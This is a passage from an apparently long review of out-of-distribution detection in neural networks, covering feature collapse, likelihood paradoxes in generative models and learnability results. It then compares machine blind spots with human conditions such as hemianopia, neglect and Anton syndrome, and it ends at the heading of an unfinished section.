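Detectors do well when the unfamiliar inputs look very different from the training data and the features come from a broadly trained encoder. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) tested a nearest-neighbour detector that used features from one such encoder, DINOv2. The detector distinguished images in ten specialised collections, such as satellite photos and colon slides, from pictures from entirely different fields with an average AUROC of 0.996.

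Detectors can also work well when the unfamiliar class resembles the familiar ones. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, repeatedly retrained a document classifier, each time leaving out one type of document, such as memos or CVs. Plain Mahalanobis distance then detected the omitted type with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

No single method works best everywhere. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on images in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their own method was the only one to rank in the top three for every dataset and network tested. They derive it from explicit assumptions about what the unfamiliar data look like, and show that different assumptions lead to different detectors.

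Detectors that work on images may not work on other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, barely above chance. Even probes trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar materials averaged only 0.543. So in most settings, the models' features seem to contain little information that any simple detector could use.

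### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

Classifier training encourages feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs get the same features as familiar ones. The network has to separate cats from trucks, but training doesn't reward it for separating cats from animals missing from the training data.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photos of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photos of dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. Although people can easily tell the two animals apart, Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

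One way to prevent collapse is to limit how far the network can shrink or stretch the difference between two inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues describe this as a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

where f is the network that computes the features, d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. The upper limit, which gives the method its smoothness, stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

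Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both properties with spectral normalisation and residual connections. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + g(x) instead of g(x). If g stretches differences by a factor of at most c, where c < 1, it can cancel at most a fraction c of the original difference, so the sum preserves at least a fraction 1 − c.

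This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c at 0.5, one layer preserves at least half of a difference, but ten layers might preserve only a thousandth. The lower limit also can't hold for all inputs if the network has fewer features than the picture has values. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and any continuous function that compresses every such picture into a few hundred features must give some different pictures identical features. Finally, the constraint measures distance in pixels, regardless of how important the difference is. Two road scenes that differ only in the colour of a distant traffic light are close in pixels, so the constraint allows their features to be close too.

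Even so, the method works on standard tests. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small photos of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and used photos of house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar inputs. Their density score reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for softmax uncertainty and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks, which takes about five times as much computation. In another test, the densities of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing overlapped in two older networks without these design choices, but not in a residual network with spectral normalisation. The networks had different architectures, so the smoothness constraint may not fully explain the difference.

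Two papers support the idea that improving classification can worsen detection of unfamiliar inputs. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that training a network to pack each class more tightly made detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) links the same kind of packing to a surprising blindness to simple geometric patterns.

### Training on a single domain

Feature collapse should be worst when all the training images come from one domain, such as colon slides. Every slide shows stained tissue under a microscope. That would distinguish a slide from a chest X-ray, but it doesn't help a model tell one type of tissue from another. *Domain Feature Collapse* argues that training will therefore discard this information.

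Yang and colleagues divide a picture x into class features, which determine the label y, and domain features x_d, which are independent of the class features. They then assume that training finds features z that minimise

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises keeping information about the picture, and the second rewards information about the label. The second term is the same for all features that retain everything relevant to the label, so the best of these keep the least information about the picture. Information about the domain adds to the first term without improving the second. The minimum is therefore at I(x_d; z) = 0, where the features contain no information about the domain.

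The proof idealises training, since real networks rarely compress this thoroughly. It also covers only the pictures in the training set. A network can ignore the pink stain when every slide has it, but the theorem doesn't determine what features the network will produce for a picture with completely different colours.

To cover partial collapse, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which relates information to the lowest possible error rate. For a question with two answers, such as whether a picture belongs to the domain, it reduces to

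H(error rate) ≥ H(answer) − I(answer; z)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If both answers are equally common, H(answer) is 1 bit. Features with no information about the answer then force an error rate of 50%. With 0.1 bits, the error rate is at least 32%, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%. The inequality also works in the other direction, since an error rate of 1% proves that the features contain at least 0.92 bits. A high error rate proves much less, because the detector may be making poor use of information that is there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their experiments do not show that the information is zero.

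They tested the theory on 11 single-domain collections, which also included playing cards, butterflies, food, rocks and yoga poses. In each, they left a third of the classes out of training, and repeated this with five random choices of classes. They used the left-out classes as unfamiliar inputs from the same domain, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photos and chest X-rays as inputs from other domains.

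Their remedy is a filter that runs before the ordinary detector. The filter computes a picture's DINOv2 features and measures the distance to the fiftieth-closest training example. It flags the picture if that distance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that 99% of training pictures pass. The ordinary detector, which uses the classifier's own features, then checks the pictures that pass.

The next table shows the average FPR@95 for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on each collection. The table leaves out the rocks, which they treated as an outlier.

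| Detector | New class, same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ReAct (limits large activations) | 71.9% | 47.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Filter, then ReAct | 72.3% | 4.1% |
| Filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Filter, then Mahalanobis distance | 60.0% | 11.8% |
| DINOv2 nearest neighbours alone | 79.7% | 0.9% |

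On the colon slides, the filter cut ReAct's error rate for other domains from 61.2% to 0.7%. For chest X-rays alone, the rate fell from 41.0% to 0.4%. For the rock collection, the filter cut a nearest-neighbour detector's error rate only from 61.8% to 52.5%. The collection includes unusual pictures, such as a photo of a marble countertop, which raise the threshold so much that pictures from other domains pass too. Setting the threshold to pass 98% of training pictures instead of 99% lowered the error rate to 27.9%.

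The paper's headline example is slightly wrong. It gives 53% as the error rate for detecting that handwritten digits are unfamiliar to a medical classifier. In the detailed results, 53.0% is the MSP's average error rate across eight unfamiliar datasets with the colon classifier, and the rate for digits is 38.2%.

With the colon classifier, the MSP had an error rate of 96.1% on pictures of textures, about as bad as chance. Mahalanobis distance had an error rate of 13.2% using the same network's features. By Fano's inequality, those features must have contained at least 0.56 of the 1 bit needed to tell slides from textures. The MSP failed because it didn't use this information, not because the encoder had destroyed it. In the terms used for other gaps, most of the evidence was unused, and the encoder may have lost only part of it.

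*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a more cautious follow-up from the same group, describes how training concentrates the features' variation in the few directions that separate classes. This concentration is measured by the effective rank, which equals n when the variation is spread evenly over n directions. In six of eight collections, the effective rank was close to the number of classes, although the network had 2,048 features. In 38 of 40 training runs, pictures from other domains still varied more than familiar ones outside the main directions. The features therefore usually retain some trace of unfamiliarity, but it is small, and standard scores give it too little weight.

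The follow-up also replaces the filter with a change to training. The classifier learns to reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes, and after training it runs without DINOv2. This lowered the average error rate on other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the detector. Starting from a broadly trained encoder is not enough, because ordinary fine-tuning on one domain causes the collapse again.

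Neither remedy solves the harder problem of detecting new classes within the same domain. With the filter in place, the error rate for these classes remained between 60% and 72% for this network. DINOv2 alone did even worse, because it had never learned the distinctions between types of tissue. A hospital could use the filter to catch a misplaced X-ray, but should not rely on it to catch a type of colon tissue missing from the training data.

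### When house numbers look more likely than the training data

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that generative models trained on pictures of things like cats and trucks assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the kinds of pictures they were trained on. This was surprising because generative models learn about whole pictures rather than the differences between classes, which seemed likely to help them avoid these problems.

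After training on CIFAR-10, Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. House numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, compared with 3.386 for the training pictures and 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 pictures, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 values, so house numbers took on average about 3,300 fewer bits per picture than new CIFAR-10 pictures. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. The same happened with two other types of generative model, and averaging five Glow models did not help. Pictures of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

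The effect is not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not prefer CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the variation in the pixels. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the training data. If the two averages are equal, the difference in average log-likelihood is approximately

½ Tr[ ∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_new − Σ_train) ]

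where x₀ is the average picture, ∇² log p measures how the log-likelihood curves around it, Σ_new and Σ_train are the covariances of the two sets of pictures, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. When the log-likelihood falls away in every direction from x₀, the curvature is negative, so pictures with less variation get a higher likelihood.

For example, suppose a model correctly learns that a pixel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Apart from a constant, its log-likelihood for a value v is −v²/2. This averages −0.5 on training pictures and −0.25 on new pictures with the same mean but a variance of 0.5, so the model gives the new pictures a higher log-likelihood on average even though it fits the training data perfectly. Consistent with this account, making real pictures greyer raised their likelihood. But the approximation is crude, and the detailed analysis covers only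 a simplified version of Glow.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews other explanations that researchers have proposed. One, based on typicality, is that uniform pictures can have a very high density even though the model would almost never generate one. For example, if 3,072 pixel values are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the most likely picture has a value of 0 everywhere, but almost every real draw lies about 55 units away from it (√3,072). A rival explanation is that the learned density contains errors, since a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers almost no density. A third is that likelihood mostly reflects low-level features, such as smoothness, that different collections of pictures share. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) notes that the failure is strongest when the training pictures are more complex than the new ones, which fits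 this third explanation.

These explanations suggest different repairs. A typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Likelihood ratios compare the model's likelihood with that of a second model that captures only background patterns, and complexity corrections adjust the likelihood for how easily a picture can be compressed. Likelihood regret measures how much the likelihood would rise if part of the model were refitted to that one picture. Another method penalises inputs on which several generative models disagree. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that all these methods reduce the model's response to one or a few numbers, and so discard much of what the model computed.

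None of these repairs has fully solved the problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* found that partly trained models usually detected unfamiliar pictures better than fully trained ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better density model makes a better detector. Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of image features less accurate, and its detection improved steadily. They also found that a modern diffusion model could fail badly. Researchers were still proposing fixes in 2026, in papers such as *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*.

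The most promising fix is to compute likelihood on features instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) fitted a diffusion model to the output of a pretrained encoder. Its likelihoods detected unfamiliar pictures about as well as leading methods. They conclude that the problem is the use of likelihood on raw pixels, not likelihood itself. However, the detector again depends on an encoder, so it cannot distinguish pictures that the encoder maps to the same features.

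### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think none of these repairs fixes the underlying problem. A detector is meant to identify inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Distance methods instead measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence methods measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. These properties often occur together, but not always.

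An ordinary photo of a desk with a laptop and a mug may split a classifier's confidence between two correct labels. Li and colleagues found that confidence methods separated such photos from truly unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Detectors also make the opposite error, accepting unfamiliar pictures as familiar. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average were accepted when the threshold let 95% of familiar ones through. On pictures of striped textures, the confidence methods did no better than chance.

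Even when a model's features contain the information needed to detect an unfamiliar input, distance methods can still miss it, because most features are irrelevant to that kind of input and obscure the useful ones. When Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar pictures to choose the best directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them without knowing what kind of input to expect.

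The usual improvements do not remove these problems, in their view:

- An ensemble flags inputs on which several networks disagree. With unlimited training data the networks would all agree, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist.
- An extra "anything else" class works only for inputs like the examples used to train it. A network that learned the class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice.
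- Training a network to be unsure about a set of unusual pictures improved most detection results. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, which the network should have been able to handle.
- Larger encoders help slowly. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features of familiar and unfamiliar photos. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, its AUROC fell short of perfect by more than 5 percentage points in a difficult test.

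They call this last shortfall irreducible, but that overstates it because the classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might separate features that a linear boundary cannot. The result better supports their other point, that ordinary detectors fall well short of what the features allow. Balachandran found the same in 19 other settings, where a linear classifier with access to labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it.

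A defender of existing methods can reply that the right question has no answer without further assumptions. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar) × prior odds

Training data can be used to estimate p(x | familiar), but nobody knows p(x | unfamiliar) in advance. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values are centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, with the same spread. The best rule flags high values. A perfect density model of the familiar data would also flag −2, although that value is far more likely to be familiar. If the unfamiliar values were centred on −2 instead, the best rule would flag low values. Every detector therefore depends on some guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and "far from the training data" is a reasonable default.

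The default works for a chest X-ray among colon slides when the encoder has had broad training, but much less well for a new type of colon tissue. Li and colleagues are right that a good score on one benchmark shows little about performance on another, but their evidence doesn't justify abandoning detectors where engineers know which mistakes to expect and can test for them.

### When detection is possible at all

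*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) examines which assumptions make it possible to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, extending results first published in 2022. A learner receives only examples of familiar inputs and must produce a rule that separates them from unfamiliar ones. The distributions it will face are unspecified, except that they belong to a known set. Fang proves that in several such settings, no learner can succeed, and identifies practical conditions under which one can.

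The simplest obstacle is overlap. If the same input can come from either familiar or unfamiliar data, no detector can always classify it correctly. This includes the case where a detector receives only the codes for pictures, and a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one have the same code, because the code has lost the information needed to tell them apart.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 work. However many examples the learner has, a new input that differs from all of them might still come from the same source as the examples. Without some further assumption, infinitely many explanations fit the same examples.

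The detector can avoid this problem if every unfamiliar input is guaranteed to be more than a distance τ from every familiar one. Anything within τ of a training example must then be familiar, so the detector can accept it and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples are added.

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of successful learning. In uniform learning, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. In non-uniform learning, the procedure eventually stops with a good detector, but no number of examples set in advance is enough for every case. The table gives their main results, all of which assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap.

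| Further assumption | Can a learner succeed? |
|---|---|
| None | Not in general |
| A minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes, and uniformly if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| A density without abrupt changes, for either kind of input | Yes, and uniformly if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| A convex familiar region (one without holes or dents) | Not with two or more dimensions |
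| A convex familiar region, over which familiar inputs have a density | Yes, but not uniformly |

They suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have such properties. But the guarantees can require enormous amounts of data. If two features each range from 0 to 1, covering every square of side 0.1 takes 100 examples, and the equivalent for 20 features takes 10²⁰. Detectors can work at all because real data usually occupy a small part of this space, but engineers rarely know how small that part is.

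The gap also has to exist where the detector measures it. Dogs and cats differ clearly in photographs, but their features overlapped in the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so a theorem that assumes a gap between those features gives no guarantee for that network.

### Gaps on familiar inputs

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input without a single false alarm would not flag a user's question about how many r's are in "strawberry", because both the word and the question are common. The model has to recover letters from tokens in ordinary words as much as in strange ones.

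Many other gaps also leave the input looking ordinary. A dog facing left is as familiar as a dog facing right, even if the encoder gives them nearly the same code. A street scene looks ordinary even if a warning light flashed between two sampled frames. A question typed without an attachment is ordinary text, so a detector that receives only the text has no basis for flagging it. The lower-cased sentence "it will cost us jobs" is normal English whether the writer meant "us" or the United States.

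Balachandran found by accident that a detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far worse than chance. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the classifier had trained on memos, and the examples used to fit the detector included them, so the detector had correctly treated them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911. In the first test, a linear reader with access to labels could separate memos from the other documents perfectly, which shows that a system can fully represent a difference between inputs without either kind being unfamiliar to it.

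*AP-OOD* (2026), which develops a detector for text, distinguishes between flagging inputs outside the training distribution (OOD) and identifying prompts that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully. Suppose a chatbot receives 990 familiar questions and 10 unfamiliar ones, and gets 100 of the familiar ones and 8 of the unfamiliar ones wrong. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 10 unfamiliar questions, including the 2 answered correctly, but miss the 100 errors on familiar questions. It would catch 8 of the 108 errors, or about 7%.

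A detector may help with a perceptual gap when the cause of the error also makes the input unusual. Few photos are completely black, so a blank frame should stand out. Glitch tokens are rare in training text, so counting how often each token occurred would find many of them. A scan from a new type of machine may also look different enough for a detector to flag it.

Engineers need to know which differences between ordinary inputs the system can perceive and how often it uses them correctly. They can't infer this from how common an input is. More training data can even make a gap in perception harder to notice, because each additional occurrence of "strawberry" makes the word more familiar to the model without necessarily teaching it where the letters are.

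## Neglect and unnoticed blindness in people, compared with machines

People can also miss large gaps in what they perceive, even in places they know well. Every healthy eye has a blind spot that few people notice. After a stroke, some people lose half their sight without realising it, and a few go completely blind but insist they can see. Neurologists have studied such patients for more than a century, and some of their explanations apply to machines too.

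### The eye's blind spot

The eye has no light-sensitive cells at the point where the optic nerve leaves it. In the 1660s the French physicist Edme Mariotte, who had seen in dissections that this point lies to one side of the centre, tested what happens to light that falls on it. He fixed a small round piece of paper to a dark wall at eye level, and another about two feet to its right and slightly lower. With his left eye closed, he kept his right eye on the first paper and slowly backed away. When he was about ten feet from the wall, the second paper disappeared.

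The blind spot is about five degrees wide, enough to hide a five-centimetre disc on a screen 60 centimetres away. People overlook it partly because each eye covers the other's blind spot. With one eye closed, the brain fills the gap from the surroundings, so a striped wall looks striped all over.

*Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger et al., 2017) tested whether people trust what the brain fills in less than what they really see. Volunteers kept their eyes on a point between two striped discs, wearing glasses that showed each disc to only one eye, and had to choose the disc with unbroken stripes. In some discs, the stripes in a small central patch ran at right angles to the rest. If the patch fell inside a blind spot, the brain filled in the stripes and the disc looked unbroken.

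In the key trials, both discs looked unbroken, but the centre of one lay in a blind spot. Only that disc could be hiding a patch, so the sensible choice was the other one. The volunteers tended to choose the disc in the blind spot instead. Over five experiments with 100 people, putting a disc there raised the rate at which they chose it from 50% to roughly 64%, an increase of about 14 percentage points (plausible range 11 to 17).

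The bias was about nine points smaller at nearby positions. When the task was to find the disc with the patch, volunteers tended to choose the one outside the blind spot, so they didn't simply favour a location.

Since the two discs looked the same, the uneven choices mean that some process in the brain treated them differently. Ehinger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the brain compares its prediction with the signal from the eye. Real stripes produce small mismatches, whereas the blind spot sends nothing that could contradict the prediction. The brain would then favour the filled-in stripes because they produce no error signal.

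### Losing half the visual field

Hemianopia is blindness in the same half of the visual field in both eyes, usually after a stroke. A person with left hemianopia who looks at the centre of a clock sees the numbers from 12 to 6 but not those from 7 to 11. The missing half is like the space behind one's head, which doesn't look like anything, not even black.

Estimates of how often stroke patients fail to notice visual field loss vary widely. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* (Howard and Rowe, 2018) reviews three studies. Celesia and colleagues found that 62% of 32 patients were unaware of their loss. *Anosognosia for obvious visual field defects in stroke patients* (Baier, Geber and Müller-Forell, 2015) found that 19% of 54 patients were unaware. In *A Prospective Profile of Visual Field Loss following Stroke* (Rowe, Wright and colleagues, 2013), 16% of 479 patients with field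 loss did not complain of it.

Chance can't account for the difference between the two smaller studies. Given their sizes, the true rate could plausibly lie between 45% and 77% for Celesia's study and between 10% and 31% for Baier's, and these ranges don't overlap. Timing is a more likely explanation. Celesia's group examined patients within 24 hours of the stroke, and Baier's group within a week. In a few days, a patient has time to discover the blindness by bumping into a door frame or missing the start of a line of print. Confusion probably doesn't explain the higher rate in Celesia's study, because that study excluded patients with dementia and psychiatric disorders.

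The 16% is the share of patients with field loss who did not complain of it. Patients can know about a loss without complaining of it, which would make the figure too high as a measure of unawareness. The choice of patients, however, probably lowered it. *Vision In Stroke cohort* (Rowe, Wright and colleagues, 2017) describes 915 stroke survivors whom hospital teams had referred because they suspected a visual problem. Their eyes were first examined a median of 22 days after the stroke. Patients who complain are more likely to be referred, so a study of referred patients will miss many who have noticed nothing. Of the 479 with field loss, 10.6% reported no visual symptoms, so about a third of those who did not mention the field loss had noticed some other problem with their sight.

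*When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites other studies in which the share of patients with hemianopia who were unaware of it was as high as 88%, and concludes that more than half are unaware at first. Most accept it once a clinician maps their visual field, though for some the unawareness lasts for months. Sight can also return. In *Persistent visual impairments following mild-to-moderate ischemic stroke*, 9 of 16 patients with abnormal visual fields had improved substantially when retested, on average three and a half months later.

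Slow losses are even easier to miss. Macular degeneration, an eye disease common in old age, destroys the centre of the visual field over years. In one study cited by Michel and colleagues, 56% of 153 patients were unaware of their blind areas. Some of these areas were 30 degrees wide, about six times the width of the natural blind spot.

People can lose colour vision without noticing. One patient described every object as greyish, and when doctors pointed out the problem, he blamed the lighting. They asked whether it was hard to eat food without colour. He said it wasn't, because one knows what colour food is: "Spinach, for example, is just green."

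### Blind patients who insist that they can see

Anton syndrome is blindness that the patient denies, often while describing things that are not there. It usually follows damage to the visual areas at the back of both halves of the brain. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man whose earlier strokes had damaged the left side of his brain before he had a new bleed on the right. His pupils still reacted to light, so the pathway from his eyes was at least partly intact. But he didn't blink when something moved suddenly towards his face, and he could recognise objects only by touch.

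Five days after he was admitted to hospital, and after brain surgery, the patient could give his name, the month and the hospital's name, and could follow simple instructions. He also said he could see. When the doctors held up scissors, he said he saw a white coat. Another time he misidentified a watch, and when they corrected him he insisted he had been right.

By the end of the first month he could identify objects held close to his face, and he acknowledged that his vision was poor. He later became largely independent at home, although he still had tunnel vision 28 months after the stroke. Ferreira and colleagues had no formal tests for delirium and could not rule it out, so some of his early answers may have come from general confusion.

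A white coat is a reasonable guess about what someone would see in a hospital. Other patients with Anton syndrome also seem to rely on sounds and context. An early description suggests that a patient who hears a match being struck may believe they see the flame. Yet the syndrome is rare. According to *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, most people blinded by damage to the brain's visual areas neither deny their blindness nor invent what they see, so this damage alone is not enough to cause the syndrome.

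### Neglect

People with hemispatial neglect fail to attend to one side of space, usually the left, after brain damage, and loss of sight alone does not explain this failure. The condition affects more than 40% of patients with stroke damage on the right side of the brain and 20% of those with damage on the left, according to *Visuospatial Neglect* (Zebhauser, Vernet and colleagues, 2019).

Doctors often test for neglect with a cancellation task, in which the patient tries to cross out every bell on a sheet covered with small drawings. A patient with severe left neglect crosses out bells only on the right, sometimes the same ones repeatedly. If the patient later notices a bell further left, they may ask "Did you trick me?" or suggest that the examiner has just put it there. Others leave the food on one side of their plate, and when someone turns the plate, they ask whether they have been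 given more.

Patients also make excuses for missing targets, such as "I was tired" or "This task was boring". They aren't necessarily lying. Zebhauser and colleagues note that people with neglect often have impaired planning and self-control, and that invented explanations are common in people with these impairments.

Neglect can extend to scenes that a patient only imagines. In 1978 Bisiach and Luzzatti asked patients from Milan to describe the Piazza del Duomo, the city's cathedral square, from memory. When the patients imagined standing at one end of the square, they named the buildings on their right. When they imagined standing at the opposite end, they named the buildings they had left out and omitted those they had named before. They remembered the whole square but could report only half of it at a time.

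Marshall and Halligan (1988) showed that neglected information can also influence a choice. They gave a woman with left neglect two drawings of a house, identical except that flames were coming out of the left side of one. She judged the drawings to be the same. Asked which house she would prefer to live in, she reliably chose the one that was not on fire, although she thought the question was silly. Not every patient shows this preference. When Bisiach and Rusconi (1990) gave similar drawings to four patients, two consistently preferred the burning house. Their choices also imply that they registered a difference, but not that they understood it as a fire.

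Neglect and hemianopia can look alike at the bedside, and many patients have both. There are several ways to tell them apart:

- A person with hemianopia usually turns their eyes and head towards the blind side without being told to, and so does well on cancellation tests. A person with neglect does not explore the neglected side.
- The blind area in hemianopia ends sharply at the midline and moves with the eyes. Neglect fades in gradually and can also affect touch, hearing and movement.
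- Drawing attention to the neglected side can help for a while, but does nothing for hemianopia.

Kooistra and Heilman (1989), in *Hemispatial visual inattention masquerading as hemianopia*, used eye position to distinguish inattention from hemianopia. Their patient seemed blind in her left visual field when she looked straight ahead or to the left, but less so when she looked to the right. True hemianopia would have affected the same part of her visual field wherever she looked. When she looked to the right, the test objects still fell on the same parts of her retinas, but they now lay in a part of space that she could attend to.

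In a related condition called extinction, the problem can depend on competition between stimuli. A patient notices a finger moving on the left if nothing else moves, but misses it if another finger moves on the right at the same time.

Objects shown in a blind area can still affect behaviour. *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a man who had lost the upper half of his visual field and denied it. He never deliberately responded to anything shown there, but he reacted faster to an object in the lower half if an identical one had first appeared in the upper half.

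### Why patients do not know

Many theories of unawareness began with patients who did not realise that one side of their body was paralysed. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski described two such patients in 1914 and introduced the term anosognosia for their unawareness.

Unawareness of a deficit is not simply a by-product of neglect, in which patients ignore one side. *Unawareness of disease following lesions of the right hemisphere* (1986), a study of 97 patients, found that each condition can occur without the other. Gainotti (2026) notes in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia* that patients still deny their paralysis when doctors move the paralysed arm to the side they can attend to. Neglect also cannot explain unnoticed loss of colour vision, because that loss need not be on one side.

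Researchers have proposed four main explanations.

#### Loss has to be discovered

In 1990 the neurologist David Levine proposed that losing a sense produces no direct signal of the loss, so patients have to infer it from their own failures. Someone who can't see on the left, for example, might realize this only after repeatedly bumping into things on that side.

The evidence from vision fits the theory well. People with hemianopia or loss of colour vision often discover the problem only when they fail a test they expected to pass. The theory also explains why doctors find less unawareness a week after a stroke than on the first day, and why slow eye diseases go unnoticed for years.

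Levine's theory that patients must discover their deficits has difficulty explaining those who have had every chance to do so. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) describes people who still deny that they are paralysed after doctors have shown them that their arm doesn't move. Levine answers that discovery requires reasoning, so other mental impairments can prevent it. However, some patients who deny their paralysis have largely intact mental abilities, and several studies have found that unawareness is separate from general mental decline.

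#### The brain fails to compare expectation with result

When a healthy person decides to lift an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like and compares that prediction with the signals from the arm. If the arm doesn't move, the mismatch produces an error signal. The neurologist Kenneth Heilman has argued that a patient who no longer forms the intention to move also makes no prediction, and so never detects a mismatch. In other patients the comparison itself may fail.

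Michel and colleagues extend this idea to vision, with the slogan "no news is good news". In their account, people continue to believe that their vision is normal until an error signal changes their mind. There are three ways in which this can fail:

- The brain fills in the missing input, and the patient mistakes the result for something seen.
- The brain no longer forms an expectation of normal vision, so it has nothing to compare the input with.
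- An error signal arises, but the systems that should use it to revise the patient's beliefs don't work properly.

Filling in can't be the whole explanation for Anton syndrome. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost their sight have vivid hallucinations but know that they can't see. Many patients who deny their blindness don't describe imaginary objects. Patients with Anton syndrome may also be unable to tell what they imagine from what they see. Even healthy people can't rely on their sense of certainty to tell the two apart, as Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) report in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*.

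A missing expectation could explain some of these other cases. The brain uses some of the same areas to see and to imagine seeing, so a patient who loses such an area to a stroke may lose both sight and the ability to recall what seeing was like. If this is right, people should find a partial loss easier to notice than a complete one. In several published cases, patients first became aware of their loss when some of their vision returned, as Ferreira's patient did. But these are individual cases, and time or repeated questioning could also have made the patients aware. Some people with damage to the early visual areas can still form mental images, so the explanation won't work for everyone.

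Evidence from treatment offers further support. According to Gainotti, a 2025 review of treatments for unawareness of paralysis found that having patients compare what they intended with what happened, or watch themselves on video, produced longer-lasting improvements than exercises that direct attention to the neglected side. An outside error signal seems to make up for the one patients lack.

#### The patient does not update a belief

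A patient might not change their mind despite clear evidence of a problem. In a test that Langer and Bogousslavsky describe, people guessed a word from a series of clues. Patients who were unaware of their paralysis tended to keep their first wrong answer after new clues had ruled it out. Michel and colleagues similarly report that patients unaware of their vision loss (hemianopia) were more overconfident about riddles than patients who knew about theirs.

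These results show that the two problems occur together, but not that one causes the other. The patients may have been overconfident before their strokes, or the strokes may have damaged both abilities separately. Some patients also deny one disability but readily admit another, such as back pain or a hernia. A general difficulty with updating beliefs does not easily explain this, because it should affect everything a patient believes about their health.

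Persuasion may also work only briefly. One woman with a paralysed left side gave in after repeated demonstrations and told her doctor, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am." When he asked very soon afterwards whether she really believed it, she said no.

#### The patient is protecting themselves

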